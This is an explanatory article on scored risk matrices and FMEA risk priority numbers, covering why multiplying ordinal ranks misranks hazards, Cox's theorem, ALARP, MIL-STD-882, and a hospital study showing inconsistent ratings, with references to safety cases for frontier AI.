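# Scored risk matrices in safety cases for AI systems, and whether their numbers can be trusted

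## What a scored risk matrix is and what a safety case uses it for

A scored risk matrix is a grid for ranking the things that could go wrong with a system. One axis is a short scale of likelihood (how probable or frequent a harm is), and the other is a short scale of severity (how bad the harm would be). Each cell holds a number or a priority level, and the number is often the two ranks multiplied together. One well-known version comes from a United States military standard, and others are used in shipping, offshore oil and gas, car design and, more recently, AI.

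The numbers from a scored risk matrix often go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Someone then relies partly on those numbers to decide whether people may use the system.

### Building the grid

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes a hazard from a risk with the example of water on a staircase. The water is the hazard, and the risk is the likelihood that somebody slips on it, together with how badly the fall would hurt them.

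The first step in building a risk matrix is to choose words for the ranks. In a typical example, guidance notes on risk assessment from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2023) rank likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) and severity from A (minor) to E (critical, which means multiple fatalities). The severity ranks are letters, so they can't be multiplied by the likelihood ranks. One kind of scored matrix uses 1 to 5 for both and fills each cell with the product.

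| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 5** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **Likelihood 4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last step is to group the scores into priority levels, for example 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 9 as medium, 10 to 16 as high, and 20 or more as very high. These cut-offs are made up, but Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, complains that organisations often choose their real ones just as arbitrarily, mostly for simplicity.

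The result ranges from 1 to 25 but can take only 14 distinct values. No pair of ranks gives 7, 11, or anything between 20 and 25. Quite different situations can also share a score. For example, a very likely scratch and a very unlikely disaster both score 5, so a manager who sees only the 5 can't tell which one it is.

A single cell can also cover a wide range of risk. *Safety Risk Matrices*, MOD's guidance page for its project teams, gives an example with a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year and a severity between 1 and 10 deaths (or the equivalent in injuries). The expected harm in that cell runs from 0.00001 deaths a year at the bottom corner to 0.001 at the top, a hundred times more, yet both get the same rating. This is usually called range compression. MOD acknowledges it, and calls the matrix a coarse tool that is good for comparing the risks of one system with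 each other but not for assessing absolute risk.

### One hazard through the log

The ratings are recorded in a hazard log, a table that lists each hazard with its ratings, its controls and the remaining risk. MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) sets out the procedure. To illustrate it, suppose a depot charges its forklifts' lithium batteries indoors overnight, and a faulty battery could catch fire.

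The team starts by writing down an accident sequence, because a fire could do anything from scorching a wall to killing several people. MOD admits that choosing which outcome to rate can be difficult. Suppose the team settles on a fire that kills one night worker, and rates it likelihood 3 and severity 4. The first score is 12, which is high.

The team then proposes a control, a sensor that cuts the power when a battery overheats, and names an owner responsible for fitting it. The team expects the sensor to make fires less likely but no less deadly, so it re-rates the hazard at likelihood 2 and severity 4. The new score is 8, which is medium. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls.

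The entry stays open until somebody confirms that the sensor is fitted and working. An "accountable person", who has the authority to make safety decisions, then accepts the residual risk if they judge it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (the British legal test for having done enough). MOD's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) reserves that judgement for accountable persons, so a contractor's score isn't enough for acceptance. The team records the justification and closes the entry, but never deletes it. If a sensor later fails in service, the team has to update the log.

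The score fell from 12 to 8 because the team believed the sensor works well enough to move the hazard down one band, and the multiplication doesn't check that opinion. If the bands are tenfold, the team is in effect claiming that the sensor will prevent roughly nine in ten of these fires, although the score dropped by only a third.

The team could also get a lower number without any sensor by entering "fire from a faulty battery" and "fire from a faulty charger" as separate accidents, each less likely than a fire from either cause. MOD calls this accident splitting. It also warns that experts who know the grid may, consciously or not, favour ratings that attract less management scrutiny.

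### What the score does in a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes using safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the depot, the scope is these chargers in this building. The objective is that every identified risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The argument is that the team looked for hazards thoroughly and controlled each one it found. The evidence includes the sensor's test results and the hazard log, which contains the score of 8.

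So the score of 8 helps support a claim about safety, alongside evidence of a different kind. MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) allows factual, historical, analytical, test and "judgmental" information into the same body of evidence. That seems reasonable, since no project can measure everything. But an opinion expressed as a number can look like a measurement to the person who signs the safety case.

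A safety case can use a matrix to sort hazards by which need attention soonest and which need a senior manager's signature, or to show that a risk is low enough in absolute terms. The case for the first use is much better. MOD recommends matrices for sorting but advises against relying on them for the second use. Its guidance is that teams should not use a matrix to decide whether a system meets a quantitative target, or as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. A score of 8, for example, can't show that a system meets the illustrative target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which treats a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable.

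The matrix also scores each hazard separately. A depot with forty hazards scored at 8 might be too dangerous for anyone to work in, but no cell of the matrix would show that combined risk. In its principles for inspectors, HSE expects those responsible for a risk to consider the full picture rather than each hazard in isolation.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British regulators sort risks into three regions, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sets out for sites that could have major industrial accidents. If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough. A risk between these two regions is tolerable only if it has been reduced until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP.

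The test for how far a risk must be reduced comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice (money, time or trouble) needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

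This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the law can require a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE considers spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its inspectors mostly compare what an operator does with established good practice, and weigh risk against sacrifice where there is none, as may happen with a new technology. HSE accepts that some harm will still occur even when risks are ALARP. As of June 2025, it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three-region framework (HSE, 2025).

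A matrix score is hard to use in Asquith's computation. Suppose the depot's sensor costs £40,000. The team can at least argue about whether cutting the risk from one death in 1,000 years to one in 10,000 years justifies that price, but a four-point cut in the score isn't an amount of risk they can weigh against it. The score may help the team see that the question is worth asking, but they need other information to answer it.

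### Why the ranks don't multiply

The reason four points isn't an amount goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales into four types by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

| Scale | What the numbers give | Changes that do no damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Football shirt numbers |
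| Ordinal | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

Probability and number of deaths are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero, and multiplying them gives a meaningful quantity. For example, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills four people is 0.004 expected deaths a year. Expressing expected deaths per decade instead of per year multiplies every figure by ten but doesn't change the order of the risks.

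Likelihood and severity ranks are ordinal, so severity 4 is worse than severity 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are a convention, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 would keep the same order. Krisper lists both among eight ways of numbering such ranks.

Suppose hazard A has likelihood 2 and severity 4, so it scores 8, and hazard B has likelihood 3 and severity 3, so it scores 9 and ranks first. Relabelling the severity ranks as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 turns severity 4 into 8 and severity 3 into 4. A now scores 2 × 8 = 16 and B scores 3 × 4 = 12, so A ranks first, even though the raters' judgments of both hazards are the same. Multiplication is called undefined on ordinal ranks because, although one can calculate the product, the result depends on a choice of labels that has nothing to do with the risks.

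If one hazard ranks higher than another on both scales, it has the higher product under any positive labels that keep the order. But if one hazard is likelier and the other is more severe, the choice of labels can put either one on top. This is true of 100 of the 300 pairs of cells in a 5×5 grid. These are also the pairs where a team most needs help, since it can tell without a matrix that a hazard that is both likelier and more severe is worse.

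Some arithmetic on ranks is defensible. MOD reproduces a matrix from the International Maritime Organization's guidelines that adds the two ranks, and explains that the sum works as the logarithm of the risk. This holds when each step on either scale stands for the same factor, say ten. The ranks then act as exponents, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they stand for, at least to within the width of the bands. On such a grid, A and B both score 6. The same two hazards have now been ranked with B first, with A first and as a tie, and only the tie rests on a stated assumption about what the ranks stand for.

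The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that Stevens's scheme ignores decades of developments in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that researchers routinely average ordinal data, which his rules forbid, and often get fruitful results. Both points count against a blanket ban on arithmetic with ordinal data. But they do little to justify multiplying two ranks, because the example of A and B relies only on the labels 1 to 5 being arbitrary, not on Stevens's scheme.

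### Agreement, accuracy and use

Even if an organisation fixes its labels and defines its bands properly, its ratings can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or one rater on different days, give the same rating. Validity is the degree to which the rating tracks the risk it is meant to measure.

Vague scales make ratings less reliable. If five engineers give the forklift fire five different likelihoods, at most one can be right. Krisper asks where the border lies between once a week and once a month, or between a light injury and a severe one, and notes that people's judgements also shift with their circumstances and with what they have just seen.

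However, ratings can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. All five raters might agree on a 2 because they trained together, or because they all know that a 3 means a meeting with the director. A second rater is enough to check reliability, but checking validity requires independent evidence of the real risk, such as accident records, which may be very scarce for rare disasters or new systems.

Any scored matrix raises three questions: what its numbers mean, whether different people arrive at the same ones, and whether people make better decisions with the matrix than without it. The third needs its own evidence. Producing a score might lead a team to look for hazards it would have missed, even if the score has no numerical meaning. A sound score might also change nothing, for example if the launch date was already fixed. Even for safety cases as a whole, Buhl and colleagues report little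 empirical evidence of effectiveness, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

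## The United States military matrix and the mathematics of its errors

Many of today's risk matrices draw on MIL-STD-882, the United States Department of Defense's standard for system safety, which is the practice of finding a system's hazards early enough to design them out. The Department issued the first version in July 1969 and made a safety program mandatory for everything it bought (Smith, 2008, *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*). Engineers at first sorted hazards by severity. Revision A added likelihood in 1977, when the standard began to centre on deciding which risks to accept. Severity alone is a poor guide for that decision because many faults on a military aircraft could, at their worst, kill the pilot.

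### Rating hazards without failure data

The designers of a new aircraft have no failure records for it. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) said that putting a number on a hazard's probability is "generally not possible early in the design process", and let engineers rate early designs on severity alone. For the hazards that remained, engineers could choose one of six likelihood levels, from "frequent" to "impossible", based on experience with similar systems, and had to record their reasons.

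Each level had one definition for a single item and another for the whole fleet. An "occasional" hazard was likely to occur sometime in the life of one item and would occur several times across the fleet. An engineer who couldn't say whether a valve would fail once in 2,000 flights or once in 8,000 could still say that it would probably fail during the aircraft's life. That is much less precise than a failure rate, but it's enough to distinguish the valve from a part that will almost certainly never fail.

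As an example of a risk assessment, the 1977 text also suggested giving numbers to the severity and likelihood levels and ranking hazards by a "mathematical combination" of the two. It did not specify which combination to use.

Revision B, in March 1984, added more detailed guidance for engineers and managers and, according to Smith, was the first to cover software in some detail. Revision C, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), contains three sample grids for hazards in general, each with four severity categories and five likelihood levels. On the first, each hazard gets a code, such as 2C for critical and occasional, and the codes fall into four groups, from unacceptable to acceptable without review. The example probabilities for the likelihood levels go down in tenfold steps from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, but "remote" then covers everything from 1 in 1,000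 to 1 in a million.

The second grid numbers its cells from 1 (the worst) to 20. The accompanying text explains that these numbers aren't products because multiplying gives different cells the same score, as in 2 × 6 = 3 × 4, which hides information that engineers need to set priorities. By 1993, then, the military standard behind many scored matrices contained a warning against multiplying. According to the same standard, its own 20 numbers were assigned "somewhat arbitrarily".

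The third grid determines who may accept a residual risk. A program manager can accept a low risk, but a high risk goes to the service's acquisition executive.

Revision C has a separate scheme for software, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. The scheme replaces likelihood with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. Software that could cause a catastrophe with nobody able to intervene gets the worst index, 1, which calls for significant analysis and testing. The team uses the index to decide where to focus its effort rather than to estimate risk, and a bad index doesn't make the design unacceptable.

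Revision D (2000) dropped the detailed task descriptions, and revision E (2012) dropped the numbers. Slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, list the removal of both the numerical probabilities from the table of likelihood levels and the values 1 to 20 from the grid. What remains is a code such as 3D and a word:

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
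|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic (1)** | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Critical (2)** | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| **Marginal (3)** | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Negligible (4)** | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Another likelihood level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, lists a Change 1 to revision E dated 27 September 2023. The ratings can still determine who must approve a risk. Under a U.S. Air Force supplement, for instance, a high risk at one of its test complexes needs the commander's approval.

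By then the grid had spread well beyond weapons. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, writes that revision C and AS/NZS 4360:1999, a general risk management standard from Australia and New Zealand, encouraged many organisations and consultants to adopt matrices, for purposes as different as terrorism and highway construction. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give further examples from the World Health Organization, Australian drinking water and Britain's National Health Service. NIFC's *Risk Assessment Matrix*, from the American wildfire agencies, copies the military matrix's four severity words and five likelihood words, and even its separate definitions for an individual and a fleet.

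### Cox's rules for colouring a grid

Cox wanted to know when the colours on a grid agree with the risks underneath. His proof takes likelihood and severity as running from 0 to 1, and risk as one multiplied by the other. With green for the lowest priority, red for the highest and yellow for anything in between, he set three conditions, which the project management blog Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out:

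- **Weak consistency.** Every hazard in a red cell carries more risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** Any upward-sloping line that starts in a green cell and ends in a red one passes through at least one cell of another colour. A slight increase in likelihood and severity therefore can't take a hazard straight from the lowest priority to the highest.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks should get equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk curve across the grid while the edges of cells are straight. Cox therefore demands it only at the extremes. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell, and the rule for green is the mirror image. Yellow is only for cells that lie between red and green or contain risks typical of both.

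Weak consistency alone means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. If they did, the curve of hazards with the same risk as the midpoint of that edge would cut through both cells, because it slopes downward (a likelier hazard has to be milder to carry the same risk). Some hazards in the green cell would then lie above the curve and some in the red cell below it, so those green hazards would carry more risk than those red ones, which breaks the condition.

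Red can't appear in the bottom row or the left column either. A hazard in the bottom row can have a likelihood arbitrarily close to zero, so however severe it is, its risk can be smaller than that of some hazard in the green corner cell.

With all three conditions in place, the whole bottom row and left column must be green, and nothing in the second row from the bottom or the second column from the left can be red. For a three-colour grid of 4×4 cells, only one pattern is left:

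| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 4** | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **Likelihood 3** | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **Likelihood 2** | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Likelihood 1** | Green | Green | Green | Green |

With four equal bands, this elegant result produces a grid that no safety engineer would want. The bottom row covers every likelihood up to 1 in 4, so a hazard with a 20% chance of killing everyone on board is rated green. The logic is sound, but equal bands that start at zero would put nearly all the accidents worth arguing about in the bottom row.

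Revision C's grid for accepting residual risk keeps red and green apart and has no red in its bottom row or mildest column, but it breaks the full theorem in four cells. One of them, in the second row from the bottom, rates a remote catastrophe as "high", which looks sensible given how rare "remote" is in that standard. Other grids are harder to defend. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers in one review of oil-industry matrices coloured their cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

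### How much a grid can rank

Cox's second complaint is range compression. In revision C, a hazard with a 1 in 1,100 probability of killing somebody gets the same code, 1D, as a hazard with a 1 in 900,000 probability, although the first is about 800 times more likely to kill. The "catastrophic" category is also wide, covering both a single death and the loss of the whole system.

Cox also estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. A 2×2 grid cut at 0.5 on both axes, with hazards spread evenly over it, shows why the share is so low. Every hazard in the high cell has a risk of at least 0.25 and every hazard in the low cell has less, so a team can trust that comparison. But the two medium cells hold risks from zero up to almost 0.5, which overlap with the risks in both other cells, and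 two hazards with the same rating tie. The grid can therefore reliably rank only pairs of one high and one low hazard, which make up one in eight random pairs.

The share can be higher than 10%. On the 4×4 grid above, which has seven green cells and four red ones, the same count gives 56 in 256, or 22%. The share also depends on where the hazards fall on the grid, and real hazards aren't spread evenly.

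### The two fuel leaks

The more serious criticism is rank reversal, which means rating a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses revision C. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", the top likelihood level. An ounce does negligible damage, so the first leak is rated medium on the grid for accepting residual risk. Ten pounds does marginal or even critical damage, so the second is rated high.

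However, five ounces an hour is 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds. The leak with the lower rating loses more than five times as much fuel, and a less senior official may sign for it. Revision C's first sample grid puts the two leaks even further apart, rating the weekly spill unacceptable and the constant drip acceptable with a review.

The reversal happens because "frequent" has no upper limit. The drip occurs 840 times as often as the spill, but both are rated "frequent", while the drip gets a lower severity rating because each one is smaller.

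A defender of the grid could reply that a sensible team would log the drip as one continuous leak of 52.5 pounds a week and rate it at least as severe as the spill. That would work, but nothing in the grid indicates that the team should do this. The defender could also argue that harm may not be proportional to weight. Ten pounds at once could reach a drain, while an ounce at a time might evaporate, in which case the official ranking could be right. The example proves that a grid can rank two quantities of fuel in the wrong order, but nobody has supplied the facts about fuel needed to tell whether it ranked the environmental damage wrongly.

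### When the likelier hazards are the milder ones

Cox's best-known claim is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a team would do better by guessing. This can happen when severity and likelihood are negatively correlated, so that worse hazards are rarer. An example is the earlier 2×2 grid, cut at 0.5, with every hazard on the line where likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity.

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Risk |
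|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal and shrinks as they move apart. The low cell contains the middle of the line, where severity runs from 0.25 to 0.5 and every risk is above 0.125. The medium cells contain the two ends, where no risk exceeds 0.125. Every medium hazard therefore carries less risk than every low one, so the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly, while a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time.

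Negative correlation is common because risk managers work hardest on the hazards with serious consequences, which makes those hazards rarer, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out. They therefore looked for the problem in real data on infections that people can catch from donated blood.

They estimated how common twelve infections were in Canada from public health reports for 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ran from less than one in a million (HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia) to nine in ten (Epstein-Barr virus). They judged severity on a scale from 10 to 100,000, based on health service criteria. They calculated each risk as frequency times severity, then placed the infections on a grid with six frequency bands, five severity bands and four colours. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, which clearly met the condition for Cox's problem.

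The problem itself didn't appear among the twelve. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than that of any infection rated low. Range compression did appear, since calculated risks in the low category ran from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand.

The data had a gap in the middle, so the researchers fitted a curve through the twelve infections and used it to generate four artificial ones. The matrix rated two of these medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5. It rated TT virus, a common and nearly harmless infection, low, although its risk was higher, at 10 on the fitted curve or 3 on the original figures. This is a rank reversal. The researchers concluded that Cox's theoretical concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data.

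A strong negative correlation isn't enough to produce Cox's result. The shape of the relationship and the colouring of the cells also matter. On Cox's line the largest risks are in the middle, but the curve fitted to the infections bends the other way, with its smallest risks in the middle, at a frequency of about 1 in 15,000.

### Adding ranks on logarithmic bands

The strongest technical defence of the matrix is to replace equal bands with logarithmic ones, where each step multiplies the likelihood or severity by a fixed factor, usually ten. In Vatanpour and colleagues' account, Levine (2012) proposed this mainly to fix range compression. Logarithmic bands suit accidents much better than equal bands do. Five tenfold bands can separate a yearly chance of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 20,000, while five equal bands from 0 to 1 put both in the lowest.

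On such a grid a team should add the ranks, as the International Maritime Organization's matrix does. Suppose likelihood 1 means about 1 in 100,000 a year and likelihood 3 about 1 in 1,000, while severity 3 means one death and severity 5 means 100. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has a risk of 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001 expected deaths a year. A hazard with likelihood 3 and severity 3 has the same risk, 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Adding the ranks gives both hazards a score of 6. Multiplying them gives 5 and 9, so the second hazard scores much higher even though the expected deaths are equal.

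On a 5×5 grid of this kind, multiplying the ranks reverses the order of only four of the 300 pairs of cells, but all four involve a cell that combines a rank of 1 with a rank of 5. For example, (1,5) scores less than (2,3), even though (2,3) typically carries a tenth of the risk. The underrated cells represent very rare disasters and near-certain nuisances, and a safety team needs to rank the disasters correctly.

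The infections make a good test, because Vatanpour and colleagues used logarithmic bands. They didn't add or multiply the ranks, but their published categories are enough to do both:

| Infection | Frequency rank | Severity rank | Sum | Product | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 90 |
| Cytomegalovirus | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| TT virus | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
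| SEN virus | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| HIV | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Hepatitis G | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Syphilis | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Hepatitis B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.01 |
| HTLV | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.008 |
| Hepatitis C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.004 |
| Bacterial contamination | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.003 |

The sums never rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The products rank hepatitis B above HIV, although HIV's calculated risk is ten times that of hepatitis B, and level with TT virus, whose calculated risk is 300 times that of hepatitis B. The two artificial infections rank below TT virus by sum (6 each, against 7) but above it by product (8 and 9, against 6). Adding the scores therefore removes the reversal that the researchers found, while multiplying them would have reproduced it.

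This test is easier than real life because the severity figures are powers of ten that match the ranks, so only the frequencies could cause errors.

The same rule ranks the fuel leaks correctly, provided the likelihood scale goes high enough. The drip happens 840 times as often as the larger leak, which moves it up about three tenfold steps, and is 160 times smaller, which moves it down about two, so it ranks higher.

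### What survives of the objections

Range compression still occurs in a tenfold grid, but in a milder form. One cell still covers MOD's factor of 100, but if every band has limits, that factor is the same for every cell, so a team knows how coarse its matrix is. The team loses that guarantee if a band is open-ended, like revision C's "improbable", or if many cells are grouped under one colour, which is how the infections rated low came to span a factor of a thousand.

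Rank reversal also remains possible, but only between cells whose sums differ by one. The risk ranges of two such cells overlap by a factor of ten, so a hazard near the bottom of the higher cell can carry less risk than one near the top of the lower cell. If the sums differ by two or more, the ranges don't overlap and no reversal is possible, whatever the correlation between likelihood and severity. With hazards spread evenly over the cells of a 5×5 grid, 61% of random pairs are at least that far apart, which is much better than Cox's 10%. However, hazards that have already been through years of safety work are probably concentrated along one diagonal, where the sums are equal.

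The colouring theorem is much weaker if the lowest likelihood band has a minimum above zero. Red and green cells still can't share an edge, but the rule against red in the bottom row depended on likelihoods that approach zero. With a minimum, a severe enough hazard in that row can be among the worst on the grid.

Better scales do not solve the problem Cox raised about spending. Suppose that £1 million would halve a high risk of 0.01 expected deaths a year, saving 0.005. The same money might remove five medium risks of 0.002 each, saving 0.01. A team that treats risks in order of their colour on the matrix would fund the first option, because the matrix shows neither what a control costs nor how much it reduces the risk. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Ball and Watt (2013) also accept that matrices can misrank risks, and argue that sensible spending depends on far more than likelihood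 and consequence.

Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk score is meaningless unless it reflects how the decision maker values the possible outcomes. He reproduces a US Army grid that weights severity by 0.6 and likelihood by 0.4, and complains that nobody justifies the weights. He describes the formula as a weighted product, but the scores in the grid fit a weighted sum. The difference matters because weights in a product would scale every score equally and leave the rankings unchanged. In a sum, if each step on either scale is a tenfold increase, these weights would treat an accident that is ten times deadlier as about 32 times worse. A decision maker might well hold that view, but should choose it deliberately.

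The objection that holds up best concerns the inputs. Cox warns that different users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk, and revision C makes this easy. It defines severity by the worst credible accident a hazard could cause, but likelihood by the events that create the hazard, which is only the condition that comes before an accident. Suppose fuel collects in an engine bay with a probability of 1 in 50, and the chance of a fatal fire is 1 in 100,000. An analyst who follows the definitions rates the pooled fuel as probable and catastrophic, 1B, which is unacceptable. A colleague who rates the fire gets 1D, which a manager may accept. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake, and logarithmic bands would not reduce the difference between their ratings.

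Many practitioners would object that a matrix is mainly a way to get people talking. It gives a workshop some structure, draws attention to the worst hazards and puts them on one page that a non-specialist can read. Vatanpour and colleagues agree that building one can prompt a valuable discussion of what might go wrong, as long as the result doesn't determine the decision. MOD suggests plotting uncertain hazards with error bars instead of single points, which should help senior managers see how rough the estimates are.

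This is a reasonable defence of drawing the grid, though Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. It's a much weaker defence of the scores, because a team can have the same discussion around revision E's grid, which has no numbers in its cells.

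## Multiplied ratings in failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, multiplies three ratings where most scored matrices multiply two. A team breaks a process into steps, lists the ways each step can fail, and works out the effects of each failure. It then rates every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability, where 10 means people are very unlikely to notice it in time. The product of the three is the risk priority number, or RPN, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. After making changes, it may rate the failures again to see whether their numbers have fallen.

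Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest ways of looking for hazards in advance, and it spread from aerospace and car making to hospitals in the early 1990s. It is especially popular in radiotherapy departments. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 published hazard analyses of X-ray treatment, three quarters of which used FMEA.

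### What the multiplication does

Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations of ratings but only 120 different products. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the consequences, drawing on an earlier engineering critique by Bowles. The highest possible products are 1,000, 900 and 810, while 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations. The effect of an extra point of severity also depends on the other two ratings. A failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detectability 8 gets 192, and so does one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detectability 8. One more point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

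The gaps between possible RPNs do little harm unless somebody reads the distance between two numbers as an amount of risk. A bigger problem is that RPNs can rank a minor failure above a fatal one. Suppose an infusion pump can give a fatal overdose, and a team rates this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detectability, for an RPN of 60. A wrong stock count that delays a delivery might get 3, 5 and 5, for an RPN of 75, so the team would deal with the stock count first.

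Adding the ratings would rank the overdose first, with 15 against 13. But FMEA's scales lack the constant steps that adding requires. On the occurrence scale that Shebl and colleagues' teams used, 5 meant once every six months and 9 meant once every three or four days, about 50 times as often. Yet moving from 5 to 9 raises the RPN by only 80%. Krisper points out that the severity scale covers four different kinds of effect, from annoyances to safety failures, so it's hard to say what one step means.

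Many users have noticed that severe failures can get low RPNs. At least a dozen of the studies in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review have a separate rule for severity, such as treating a failure as high-risk if its RPN is above 100 or its severity is above 8. Without the severity condition, this rule would miss some of the most severe failures, because 23 of the 100 possible combinations with a severity of 10 have an RPN below 100. The RPN cut-offs also vary a lot. Two teams that used the same published scales set theirs at 80 and 199.

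Krisper also objects to detectability ratings, questioning whether being able to detect a hazard makes it any less severe. This objection seems too harsh for a hospital, where a pharmacist can prevent harm by spotting a wrong dose before the nurse gives it. But detecting a failure only helps if someone can still act on it, and an alarm that sounds too late could get the same improved rating as one that sounds in time.

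### Two teams and the same antibiotics

In a study first published in 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested whether two competent teams analysing the same process would find the same failures and give them the same numbers. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) gives the full data. The researchers recruited two teams of seven from two London teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. Each team had at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both teams analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two intravenous antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong.

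The researchers kept the conditions as similar as they could. Both teams worked under the same hospital guidelines, used the same ten-point scales with written descriptions, and had the same start and end points for the process. Each team met four times for 90 minutes, using about 42 hours of staff time. The facilitators did not take part in the discussions.

The two teams mapped the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Shebl calls this 17%, out of the combined 100 entries, which makes the overlap look worse than it was, since each team shared about a third of its own list. But not one of the 17 got the same RPN from both teams. These are some of them:

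| Failure on both lists | First team's RPN | Second team's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Test results not checked | 168 | 280 |
| Nurse not told of a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Prescription not written | 96 | 80 |

The first team's numbers ran from 12 to 168 and the second team's from 32 to 576. The first team gave its lowest number, 12, to giving the drug to the wrong patient, which the second team scored at 168. With a cut-off of 168, the first team would have had three failures to deal with and the second team 34. With a cut-off of 200, the first team would have had none.

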